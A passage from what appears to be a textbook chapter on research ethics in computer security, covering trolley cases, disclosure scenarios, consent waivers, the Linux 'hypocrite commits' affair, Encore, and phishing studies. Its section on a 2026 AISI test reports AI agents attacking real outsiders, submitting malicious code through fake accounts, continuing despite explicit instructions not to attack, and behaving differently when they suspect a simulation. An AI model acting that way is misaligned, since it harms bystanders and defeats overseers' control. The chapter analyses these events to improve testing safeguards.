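Foot explained the difference by the kinds of duty involved. The driver will kill somebody either way, so he faces two negative duties and should do as little harm as he can. The judge would break a negative duty not to kill in order to fulfil a weaker positive duty to rescue the hostages.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that Foot's reasoning doesn't explain. The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley towards the one man. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning he should let the five die. Thomson thought it permissible to throw the switch. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Thomson doubted that the surgeon's act is worse because he needs the patient, whereas the bystander could save the five just as well if the side track were empty. If the side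 track looped back, so that the trolley would reach the five anyway unless the one man's body stopped it, the bystander would need the man too. Thomson did not believe that this extra stretch of track could make it wrong to throw the switch. According to Lillehammer, in a collection of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*, she later changed her mind about the bystander.

These cases work like controlled experiments. The author keeps the number of deaths fixed and changes one feature, and if people's verdicts change, that feature probably matters to them. In a security version, an attack might be about to cut five hospitals off from the internet. An engineer could divert the hostile traffic onto a line that serves one other hospital, or break into that hospital's servers and use them to absorb the attack. Either way, one hospital loses its connection instead of five, but many people would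 find the break-in harder to accept.

### How Kohno and colleagues built their scenarios

Foot and Thomson used verdicts about cases to test principles, whereas Kohno and colleagues apply two theories to a single case to show how the theories disagree. The team began with dozens of situations that its security researchers had met in their own work, and found that most were unsuitable.

| Problem with the early scenarios | Requirement for the final ones |
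|---|---|
| The researchers had already acted, and a committee had to respond | Somebody is deciding about their own future act |
| The possible responses were endless | There are exactly two options |
| Every theory gave the same verdict | Utilitarian and Kantian verdicts are opposite |
| The verdict depended on facts that would take a long study to establish | Each theory gives a clear verdict |

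Kohno and colleagues tried out drafts in seminars and courses, and revised whatever the audience found ambiguous. They kept three scenarios, which involve an unpatchable implant (A), stolen job applications (B) and a conference reviewer (C). Because they discarded cases on which the theories agreed, the three scenarios don't show how often the theories disagree in practice. In the simplest of their disclosure scenarios, for instance, the researchers should warn the manufacturer before the public under both theories.

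### Scenario A: the implant

Doctors are still giving the bankrupt company's leftover implants to new patients. The researchers can't tell only the doctors, because the news would leak, so they must tell everybody or nobody. The utilitarian argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.
2. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, so telling people prevents no attacks.
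3. Nobody can repair the flaw, and security researchers would learn nothing new from it.
4. If patients hear of it, some will give up the implant and lose ten years of life on average, and others will keep it and be afraid.
5. Most patients would rather not know.
6. So the researchers should say nothing.

The Kantian argument starts from the patients' right to make their own decisions:

1. People have a right to informed consent and to control over their own lives.
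2. Patients can't fully exercise that right if somebody withholds a relevant fact about a device in their bodies.
3. The right does not depend on whether using it makes patients better off, or on whether most of them want the information.
4. So the researchers should tell them.

The Kantian argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Doctors must obtain informed consent from the people they treat, but these researchers aren't treating anyone. In Foot's terms, giving strangers useful information looks like only a positive duty. But a Kantian has a good reply. The researchers would be keeping quiet because patients might make a choice that the researchers think foolish, which is closer to managing people than to merely failing to help them.

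Now suppose that an attack is possible after all. The utilitarian argument against telling the patients changes little. Take a patient who would live another ten years without the implant and another twenty with it. This patient would lose at most twenty years to a fatal attack, but would certainly lose ten if the implant were removed. Removal therefore lengthens the patient's expected life only if the chance of a fatal attack is above one half. A utilitarian would still not tell the patients, unless they could protect themselves in some easier way, such as by turning off the implant's radio.

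The Kantian verdict becomes less secure. If the announcement raised each patient's risk of attack from 0.1% to 1%, it would lead to about 765 more attacks among the 85,000 American patients. The patients' right to know would then conflict with those victims' right to be safe. If criminals already knew about the flaw, the announcement would add less risk, and the case for telling the patients would be strong again.

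### Scenario C: the reviewer

An employee of a software company reviews papers for a conference. All the reviewers have promised to keep submissions secret, and the company's leaders knew this when they let the employee take part. One paper describes a flaw in the company's product that could seriously harm millions of users and would take a long time to patch. The authors write that they will not tell the company until the conference accepts the paper. The employee must either tell the company now or say nothing.

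The utilitarian argument is for telling:

1. The company could start work on a patch at once, and check whether anybody is already exploiting the flaw.
2. This could protect millions of people from serious harm.
3. The authors would lose control over the timing, and perhaps a publication.
4. The users have far more to lose than the authors, so the employee should tell the company.

The Kantian argument is for keeping the secret:

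1. The employee has duties to the company and its users, but has also promised the authors secrecy.
2. The company accepted that promise in advance.
3. The employee could not want every reviewer to break such promises, because confidential review would then be impossible.
4. So the employee should say nothing.

The utilitarian argument includes the harm to these authors but leaves out the harm to later ones. If the breach became known, other researchers might hold back papers, or conferences might exclude company employees with useful expertise. The utilitarian verdict therefore depends partly on whether the employee gets caught, and a rule consequentialist might well side with the Kantian. The Kantian argument leaves out that the company's leaders had the authority to give up the company's own claim to be told, but not the users' claim to protection. The argument's third step also depends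 on the wording of the maxim. Confidential review might survive a known exception for grave danger to the public, much as medical confidentiality does.

The time needed for the patch affects the utilitarian case for an immediate warning, but not how binding the promise is. Suppose the conference accepts the paper after three months and publishes it two months later, and the patch takes six months. If the company learns of the flaw on acceptance, the flaw is public and unpatched for four months. An immediate warning reduces that to one month. But if the patch takes a week, it will be ready before publication either way. An immediate warning then helps only against adversaries who find the flaw on their own, so the utilitarian case for it is much weaker.

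A real reviewer could also do something better and tell the people who run the committee. They already have access to the paper, so this breaks no promise, and they can ask the authors to warn the company. Kohno and colleagues see two problems. Authors may not feel free to refuse people who are judging their paper, and a company without an employee on the committee would not get the same warning. A conference could avoid both problems by requiring authors to notify the company before they submit, though the threat of lawsuits makes that rule contentious.

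### What the scenarios leave out

Scenario A sets the chance of attack at zero, which removes what is usually the hardest part of the decision. Philosophers have made the same complaint about trolley cases. In *What does matter?*, Fried (2012) argues that discussions of harm rely almost entirely on cases where individuals make a single decision, know exactly what will follow, and can see who will suffer. A team that scans ten million devices can rarely know exactly what will follow or see who will suffer.

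Foot answered part of this objection. She pointed out that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive, whereas the judge has to make sure that his victim dies. She set that difference aside because she wanted to know whether intending a death is worse than foreseeing it when both deaths are equally certain. Kohno and colleagues defend their scenarios in a similar way. They acknowledge that the cases are unrealistic, but say that fixing the facts lets readers compare the theories without a long argument about probabilities. They also wrote scenarios in which researchers do not know when adversaries will appear, and they consider decisions under this kind of uncertainty an unsolved problem for both philosophers and security researchers.

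This is a fair defence of the scenarios as teaching material. It is less convincing as a defence of using them to find out what the field believes, because readers may not accept the stipulations. A security researcher who has spent years watching "impossible" attacks succeed may vote to tell the patients because they don't believe the risk of an attack is zero. The split in the informal poll is therefore weak evidence of a split between utilitarians and Kantians. People with several accounts could also vote more than once on the online form.

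Another objection is that researchers with several theories to choose from can pick whichever one permits the study they have already planned. A team that wants to read stolen files can appeal to the benefits of doing so, and when the benefits of its next study look doubtful, it can point out that the study violates nobody's rights. To discourage this, Kohno and colleagues ask researchers to think about ethics before they decide, to state what they stand to gain, and to publish an analysis under more than one theory.

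Publishing both analyses makes it harder for a team to hide the unfavourable one. But the team can still follow the more convenient verdict, so it should also have to explain its choice. A useful check is to apply the same reasoning to someone else's study. If the team argues that good consequences excuse its use of stolen files, it should be willing to say that the same consequences would excuse a rival's.

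### Giving each theory a weight

A researcher who has considered both arguments about the implant may still not know which theory is right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, as distinct from uncertainty about facts such as the chance of an attack. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), propose treating it in much the same way. The researcher assigns each theory a probability of being correct, and chooses the act with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

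EC(a) = c₁w₁(a) + c₂w₂(a) + … + cₙwₙ(a)

Here c₁ is the researcher's confidence in the first theory, and w₁(a) is how strongly that theory favours or opposes act a.

Suppose the researcher is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a Kantian view that allows duties to be weighed. If an announcement would lead 2% of the 85,000 patients to give up their implants, it would shorten their lives by a total of 17,000 years. On the Kantian view, silence wrongs all 85,000. Let v be the number of lost years of life that would be as bad as one of those wrongs. The researcher should tell the patients if 0.4 × 85,000 × v > 0.6 × 17,000, or v > 0.3. So the decision depends on whether withholding the information from a patient is worse than shortening that patient's life by about three and a half months.

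That question is clearer than the original, but neither theory answers it. Utilitarians have no unit for a wrong that makes nobody worse off, and strict Kantians refuse to trade wrongs for years. If we represent that refusal by making v infinite, even 1% confidence in strict Kantianism overrides everything else. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warns that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simply, partly because there is more than one reasonable way to compare theories. When theories only rank the options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest a kind of vote, weighted by how credible each theory is. With two theories and two options, the more credible theory always wins, so this researcher would say nothing, however serious the wrong.

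Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *moral parliament* gives the less credible theory more influence. The researcher imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credibility, here 60 for the utilitarians and 40 for the Kantians, and delegates bargain before they vote. The Kantians would lose a vote on the implant alone. But they might agree to silence about the implant if the utilitarians agreed to leave the stolen job applications untouched, provided each side cared more about the case it won.

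A moral parliament, in which imagined delegates for each theory bargain over what to do, suits a researcher or committee with many decisions to make. Its main weakness is that nobody has settled the rules of the bargaining, and different rules can produce different decisions. The researcher also has to imagine the delegates' arguments, and may give weak ones to a theory that would block a publication.

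### Deciding without choosing a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how judges who disagree about the foundations of law can still agree on who should win a case. He calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. It can require even less common ground than principlism, because people may agree on the verdict without sharing a principle that supports it.

Scenario A leaves no room for such an agreement, since its only two options are the ones in dispute. In real life, Kohno and colleagues suggest, the researchers could pass the decision to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. If the agency decided to tell the patients, it could work with their doctors on a message that would cause less alarm. A utilitarian could support this because fewer patients would give up their implants, and a Kantian because the patients would learn the truth. A committee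 with a deadline would probably do best to look for an option like this. But an agreement may merely reflect who is on the committee. Researchers may easily agree that a study was acceptable because they all run similar studies.

*Reflective equilibrium*, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous, requires more of each person. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise either until they fit. Suppose a researcher favours silence about the implant on the principle that nobody should spread alarming facts that do no good. Then a patient writes to ask whether the implant has a flaw. Lying to this patient seems wrong, although the truth would do no more good than before. The researcher might therefore adopt a narrower principle, which permits silence about useless and alarming facts only until somebody asks, and forbids deceiving anyone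 who does.

Reflective equilibrium is good at exposing inconsistency. One researcher told Sri Ramulu et al. about colleagues who would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall, approve of breaching China's national one, and still insist that ethics is clear-cut. They may be right about both cases, since one firewall protects a business and the other censors a population. But they then need a principle about censorship, and must accept what it implies in other cases. The method's weakness is that two careful people who start with different judgements can end with different sets of beliefs that are each consistent. It can also leave in place a prejudice that all of a person's judgements share.

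*Discourse ethics*, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas did much to develop, treats moral reasoning as a joint activity. A rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. Kohno and colleagues describe the ideal discussion as open to all and, in principle, endless. On this view, the consensus that such a discussion approaches is the closest people can get to moral truth.

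The ideal is hard to put into practice in the implant case, because inviting the patients to discuss whether they should know about the flaw would tell them about it. The researchers could instead ask people with other implants what they would want. Better still, hospitals could discuss a general rule with patients before anyone finds a flaw, which would give patients some say without revealing anything. Patients would probably still disagree, though, and since news of a flaw reaches everybody, those who would rather not know can't have a separate rule. Real discussions also have to end, and discourse ethics has no procedure for when they end in disagreement. A conference's ethics committee is even further from the ideal, since its members are experts and rarely include anybody whose pacemaker or server is at risk.

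### Disagreement and moral truth

Disagreement alone does not establish that ethics is a matter of opinion with no right answers. People often conclude this after enough of these arguments, but it is a claim in metaethics. A question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it for a long time, as when two cryptographers argue for twenty years about whether a cipher has a weakness.

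A sceptic can reply that the cryptographers agree that a working attack would settle their question, whereas no discovery would settle the dispute between a utilitarian and a Kantian who already know every fact about the implant. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people's different ways of life explain the differences between moral codes more easily than the idea that some people perceive moral facts better than others. This argument is more serious because Mackie treats disagreement as evidence and looks for the best explanation of it.

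Much disagreement about security research has more ordinary explanations. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues recalled a reviewer who objected to a study because he or she wrongly assumed that students at that university shared rooms. Other disputes arise because one side wants to publish. These disputes are little evidence about whether moral facts exist. Moral agreement also needs explaining. Everyone Thomson asked said that the trolley driver may turn and that the surgeon may not operate, although she probably asked few people outside her own circle.

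Evidence from other cultures is limited. In Lillehammer's collection, Natalie Gold reviews studies of how people in different countries judge trolley cases, and finds some support for real cultural differences. Gold accepts that one culture might understand moral facts better than another, but she leans towards *constructivism*, the view that moral truths depend in some way on the people who make moral judgements. Constructivists can still say a verdict is mistaken, for example because it conflicts with standards the person making it accepts.

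Both theories may also be wrong about the implant. The utilitarian says silence is required, and the Kantian says it is forbidden. Perhaps it is permissible either to tell the patients or to say nothing. In that case, a researcher who chose either option after careful thought would have done nothing wrong.

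## Experiments on people who have not agreed to take part

The researchers who found the flaw in the implant could not ask patients whether they wanted to know about it without revealing it. Many security experiments have a similar problem, and the researchers decide for other people that they will take part. A team that wants to see how people react to a trick has a reason not to warn them, and a team that measures the internet through strangers' computers may have no practical way to reach the owners.

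### Consent, and doing without it

*Informed consent* is agreement that people give freely after they understand what a study involves and how it might affect them. They can normally withdraw it later. *Deception* means deliberately making people believe something false about a study, such as that someone else is running it or that no study is taking place. *Debriefing* means telling them the truth afterwards and answering their questions.

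A *waiver of consent* is a review board's permission to go without consent. Under the Common Rule, the American regulation on human subjects, a board can grant a waiver only if a study meets these conditions:

- It carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the level of risk that people meet in daily life.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable data, data without identities would not practicably serve.
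- The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
- The researchers tell participants the relevant facts afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

The fourth condition is awkward for a Kantian, because if people have a right to decide whether to take part, every waiver overrides that right. The condition makes more sense if it protects people's other claims, such as control over their private information.

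Researchers who lack *actual consent*, meaning what somebody agreed to, often say that people would have given it. This can mean two things. *Presumed consent* is a prediction about what a particular person would say, as when paramedics treat an unconscious stranger. *Hypothetical consent* is what a reasonable, well-informed person would say, whatever the particular person thinks.

Suppose a team wants to send a fake phishing e-mail, a message that tricks people into giving away a password, to an accountant who has often said that she hates such tests. She has not consented, and the team can't presume that she would. A reasonable accountant might still agree, because the test could save the firm from a theft. But that is only an argument that the test is a good idea, which gives the team a reason to ask her but doesn't show that she has given up any right. Presumed consent should count for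 more, but it is a guess about what someone would agree to, and researchers don't need it when they can ask.

### Five patches for Linux

Linux is the program at the core of Android phones and most of the world's servers. Anyone can e-mail a proposed change, or patch, to its maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into each part. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to find out whether an adversary could hide a vulnerability in a patch that seemed to fix a small bug. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

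According to a timeline from the official review, quoted by Pavel Machek (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the researchers sent maintainers five patches under two false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. One was a genuine fix sent from the wrong account. The researchers meant each of the other four to contain a flaw, but one turned out to be harmless because they made a mistake in it.

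Wu and Lu described several safeguards in their paper. They kept each patch under five lines to save the maintainers' time. They worked only by e-mail, and if a maintainer approved a patch, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch, and supply a correct one. This procedure would usually work, but it relied on maintainers replying before they applied the patch. If a maintainer had applied it first, the flaw could have begun to spread toward users before the researchers knew.

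Wu and Lu explained in a letter, quoted in LWN's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame* (2021), that they did not ask their university's review board beforehand because they "did not think this is human research". According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, they consulted the board only when the conference's reviewers advised it, and the board decided that the study involved no human subjects. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying the patching process instead of individuals and collected no personal information.

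That argument is weak, because the process the researchers studied consists of people reading patches. They wrote to particular maintainers, lied to them, and recorded whether they noticed the flaw. The results describe how well individual people did their jobs, and the researchers got them by interacting with those people. The maintainers also had no chance to refuse, so the study would fail most tests for whether people are being used merely as a means.

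Wu and Lu announced the paper on Twitter in November 2020, and other researchers complained to the conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The affair became widely known only in April 2021, because Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, mistook some poor patches from another member of the Minnesota group for a further experiment. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* explains that the patches came from a separate project on finding bugs automatically. The University of Minnesota keeps a list of documents that gives the dates of most of what followed.

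| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 April | Kroah-Hartman's ban on patches from the university becomes public, and the computer science department suspends the research |
| 22 April | The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, a group of elected developers, says that the recent patches seem to be in good faith |
| 23 April | The foundation asks for a full list of the deceptive patches and for the paper's withdrawal |
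| 24 April | The researchers apologise |
| 27 April | The department publishes details of the patches and says that the authors are withdrawing the paper |
| 5 May | The advisory board publishes its review |
| 9 May | The department confirms the board's findings, with one small correction |

The authors withdrew the paper hours before the conference would have revoked it, according to Kernel Recipes' *linux trust* (2025), slides by one of the maintainers. The conference then stated that the paper had not followed ethical guidelines. The university still maintained that the study was not research on human subjects.

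The advisory board found that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment. It then organised 95 developers to help recheck 435 older changes from the university. Of these, 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the others had already been corrected or replaced.

Machek pointed out that nobody from Minnesota had deceived the maintainers in 2021, and asked whether the maintainers owed the group an apology too. The question was fair, at least about the student who had sent honest patches and been publicly accused of bad faith. Kees Cook, who posted the board's review, conceded that the wording of the charge was "sub-optimal". But Wu and Lu had made such a mistake likely, because once a research group has written under false names, the people it writes to can't easily tell its honest errors from its experiments. Some of the resulting harm fell on the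 group's own colleagues, whom researchers could easily forget when listing stakeholders.

Debriefing was also poor. Eight months after the researchers had submitted the patches, the foundation was still asking for a list of them. A maintainer who is told only about a bug doesn't learn that they have been in an experiment.

### Would asking have spoiled the experiment?

The researchers admitted in an open letter that they should have found a way to get permission (reported in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*). They had not asked because maintainers who knew about the experiment would have looked out for the patches.

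Some people go further and say that the maintainers would have refused. If so, that counts against the study, because the researchers could not presume consent, just as someone who takes a neighbour's car can't defend himself by saying that the neighbour would have said no.

The worry about forewarned maintainers is more serious, and it is one of the recognised grounds for a waiver. But the researchers could have asked for consent without revealing the date. If a maintainer who reviews 500 patches a year agreed to receive one planted patch at some time in the next year, each patch would have only a one-in-500 chance of being the planted one. Volunteers might be more careful than other maintainers, or read more carefully all year because of the test, which would make Linux look safer than it is. But if flawed patches got past even these volunteers, that would be stronger evidence that Linux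 had a problem.

The researchers could also have privately asked the project's leaders to approve a test. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader noted that companies send their staff fake phishing e-mails without asking each employee. Another answered that a senior person has authorised those tests, and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. The second reader is right that this makes a difference. A manager's approval gives employees somebody to complain to and somebody who can stop the test, though it is not the employees' own consent. The leaders of Linux could have provided the same protection, though they have less authority over volunteers than an employer has over staff.

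The first reader also objected to comparisons with the Nuremberg Code, the rules on medical experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, because the researchers had only wasted some people's time. A bad e-mail is indeed not comparable in scale to a forced operation, and a review board might have granted a waiver for a better version of the study. But one of the four researchers who had complained to the conference replied that harm doesn't have to be physical, and that wasted time counts. The same researcher accepted that a study can sometimes go ahead without consent if asking would defeat an important public purpose. An independent committee must then supervise the study closely, because researchers can't grant themselves the exception.

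Such a committee should have asked what the researchers could learn from three flawed patches. If maintainers reject all three, the true share of flawed patches that get through could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they approve all three, it could be as low as 37%. The researchers would have needed far more trials for a useful estimate, and each would have taken up more of the maintainers' time. They could have learned a good deal from flawed patches that had got through in the past, which their paper also studied. So the deceptive part of the study had little value to weigh against even a small wrong.

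### Encore: borrowing strangers' browsers

Wu and Lu experimented on a few people whose e-mail addresses they had. In *Encore* (2015), Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster used the computers of tens of thousands of people they could not identify.

Burnett and Feamster wanted to measure which websites governments block. The owners of at least 17 ordinary websites added a short piece of code to their pages. When somebody opened one of these pages, the code made their browser try to load a small item, such as an image, from another site that might be censored, and then reported whether it had loaded. The researchers collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries and confirmed, for example, that Iran and China were blocking YouTube.

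The visitors saw nothing unusual, but a government that recorded internet traffic might notice that their computers had tried to reach a forbidden site. Encore became controversial because of this risk to people living under repressive governments, as Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues recall in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. To reduce the risk, Burnett and Feamster limited the published tests to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. This was a good precaution because many ordinary pages already contained buttons or videos from these sites. Browsers contacted them all the time without users' knowledge, so one more request would hardly stand out. The limit also meant that Encore revealed nothing about the smaller political and religious sites on which information was scarcer.

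Review boards at two universities declined to examine the Encore study because they did not regard it as research on human subjects. The 2015 SIGCOMM conference published the paper with an unusual note at the top, in which the programme committee praised the technical work but endorsed neither the method nor the experiments. The committee added that future guidelines should forbid experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent. It did not say whether Encore had done so, although that was the main point in dispute.

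In *No Encore for Encore?* (2015), Arvind Narayanan and Bendert Zevenbergen apply established principles of research ethics to the case. They mostly raise questions for researchers rather than give a verdict, and they point to the global reach, large scale and automation of internet research. Each weakens the usual assurance that a risk is minimal. No team knows how the police behave in 170 countries. A researcher might decide not to send a request from a dangerous place, but an automated program will send it unless someone has programmed it to stop. Scale matters because small risks add up. If each of the 88,260 addresses had belonged to a different person with a one-in-100,000 chance of serious trouble, the chance that at least one of them would get into such trouble would have been about 59%.

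### Can asking put people in danger?

Burnett and Feamster argued that asking visitors for consent would have required explaining a technical experiment in many languages, without making any measurement safer. Consent might even have increased the risk, because visitors who had agreed to test for censorship could no longer truthfully deny knowing about the test.

Asking for consent could increase the danger to each person who agrees and still reduce the harm to visitors as a group, because many would refuse. Suppose the police question 10,000 visitors about requests that their browsers made. If none of them knew about the experiment, 10% are punished, which is 1,000 people. Now suppose the researchers ask first, only 5% of the visitors agree, and agreeing triples the chance of punishment to 30%. The experiment then leads to the punishment of 150 people. At these rates of punishment, asking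 reduces the total harm if fewer than a third of visitors agree. Those in the most danger would probably also be the most likely to refuse, since they know more about the local police than researchers in America do.

The calculation leaves out the danger of asking for consent. If a page displays a notice about a censorship experiment, the police may become interested in everyone who opens it, including those who refuse. The notice could endanger people whom a silent test of YouTube would not. But not knowing about the experiment protects people only if the police believe them. A visitor who has never heard of Encore can't explain why the computer contacted a banned site, and may seem to be lying.

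Whether asking would have raised the risk depends on the country and the sites tested. But if asking people is too dangerous because the police might notice, the researchers have a strong reason to think the experiment is dangerous too. They should leave that country out, or work with a few informed volunteers who can judge the danger for themselves. Not asking is easiest to defend when the web request is so ordinary that nobody would care about it. Visitors can still object that somebody used their computers without permission, but this objection is mild, because most websites do the same for advertising.

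### E-mails that fool people

A study that deceives its participants can meet the criteria for a waiver of consent. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Tom Jagatic and colleagues studied whether students at Indiana University would trust a phishing e-mail more if it seemed to come from a friend. They used public pages on social networks to identify the students' friends. When the message appeared to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered their university password on the researchers' website, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from an unknown person at the university.

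The university's review board had allowed the experiment to go ahead without prior consent. Students who expected a fake message would have behaved differently. The researchers checked the passwords but didn't store them. Afterwards they told everybody involved about the experiment and opened an online forum where students could discuss it anonymously. Thirty people complained to the campus support centre, and seven asked the researchers to remove their data.

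The small number of complaints is some evidence that the board judged the students' attitude correctly, although people who feel foolish may prefer not to complain. The friends whose names appeared on the messages have a separate grievance, because the researchers made them look like the senders of a trick, and a student who felt betrayed might have blamed the friend before the debriefing arrived. Still, the study measured something that a survey could not, since few people know how they would react to a message they believed was real. I think the waiver was justified, mainly because the risks were small and the researchers told everyone the truth soon afterwards.

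A team from Princeton and Radboud universities ran into more trouble in 2021 when it studied how websites handle requests from people who use European and Californian privacy law to ask what data a site holds about them. The team e-mailed website operators under invented names, asking about their procedures and citing the legal deadline for a reply. Many recipients ran small personal sites to which these laws might not apply. Some feared a lawsuit, and some paid for legal advice. Princeton's review board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects. After complaints, the researchers stopped sending the e-mails, apologised, and promised to delete the replies.

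Both teams lied about who was writing, but the Princeton and Radboud e-mails put more pressure on recipients. A student could delete the phishing message and lose nothing, while a blogger who deleted what looked like a legal demand might, as far as the blogger knew, end up in court. The researchers intended to ask a question, but recipients could not safely treat it as one. A pilot with a few bloggers would probably have revealed this within a day. The team could then have written only to large companies with legal departments, or said openly that the questions came from a university and that replies were voluntary. Fewer companies would have answered, and some would have been more careful about what they said, but that is a poor reason to frighten someone who runs a hobby blog.

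### An AI agent and a real maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, unintentionally involved outsiders in an experiment. It asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately left their internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most that the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records.

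In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

Somebody with a false identity offered this maintainer harmful code, as happened to the Linux maintainers in 2020. But Wu and Lu needed the Linux maintainers' reactions, whereas the institute did not need this maintainer, so its test is closer to the scan that crashed the insulin pumps. The institute could not have asked for the maintainer's consent, because it didn't know that the maintainer would be involved. Its duty to outsiders was to keep the test away from them.

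The critic Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters (Willison). The institute's account partly supports this. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. That makes the decision easier to understand but does not excuse it, because outsiders had never accepted this standard.

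Telling an agent to leave outsiders alone would not have been enough. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They altered the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in the original task might have worked better than one in a summary, but testers who know these results can't rely on such an instruction to protect strangers. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent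 harm however the models behave.

The replay also shows that testers can learn a great deal about such attacks without exposing anyone to them. However, a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected this so often. Testers might therefore claim that only the real internet gives realistic results. Wu and Lu made the same argument about forewarned maintainers, and the answers are similar. Testers can let an agent reach only selected sites, or recruit software projects whose maintainers have agreed to be targets. If neither is realistic enough, testers will have to accept a less realistic test, because strangers have no duty to improve it.

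Testers also have duties to outsiders once something has gone wrong. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for three days, since 25 July. It then worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

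People can't complain about an experiment they don't know they were in, so testers also have to look for anyone they have missed. Anthropic searched its records of past runs for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in records this search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

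Although the test did no lasting damage, the testers owe the maintainer an apology, because the maintainer spent time dealing with a deception that the institute's test had caused. If the work was substantial, they also owe the maintainer payment for it.

The investigation raised a new question of consent because investigators closely studied the records of the worst run, which contain information about real people. The institute and Anthropic let only a small number of researchers read the full records, and gave a larger group copies with sensitive information removed. Most people in the maintainer's position would probably want somebody to find out what had happened, so the investigators could reasonably presume consent to the investigation. They had less reason to presume consent to later research on the same records or to the publication of excerpts, because by then they knew who the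 maintainer was and could ask.

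## Responsibility for what others do with a published attack

People whom researchers have tricked know whom to blame. When a criminal uses an attack that researchers published, the victim could blame both the criminal and the researchers, but the researchers will usually say that only the criminal deserves blame.

Suppose the flaw that exposed a stranger's blood test is in appointment software that 2,000 clinics use. The maker has released a patch, but many clinics haven't installed it. The team that found the flaw could publish any of these:

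- A *general insight*: programmers who remember to check who is logged in often forget to check what that person may see.
- A *technique*: a method for finding such missing checks automatically.
- A *working tool*: a script that takes a clinic's web address and downloads every record.

Published attacks are *dual use*, meaning they can help both defenders and attackers. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) say the ethical dilemma arises because the same research can serve good and bad purposes. This is also true of much harmless research. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) therefore uses the term "dual-use problem" only when the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether researchers may go ahead.

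The risk depends on what attackers can do already. Here are some invented numbers for the clinics:

| The team publishes | Who can now attack | Attackers added in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 expert groups that can find the flaw themselves | 0 |
| The insight | Also 20 groups that needed only a hint | 20 |
| The technique as well | Also 200 criminals who can write a script once they know how to find the flaw | 220 |
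| The tool as well | Also 5,000 amateurs who can run a script but not write one | 5,220 |

Publishing an attack most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A working tool widens the zone to include amateurs, and a deep insight widens it to include experts, so an insight can be more dangerous to publish than a tool. An intelligence service can write its own scripts, for example, but might gain a lot from learning of a new mathematical weakness in encryption. Leaving out the code also protects people less than it did in 2020, since an amateur may now get an AI agent to write it.

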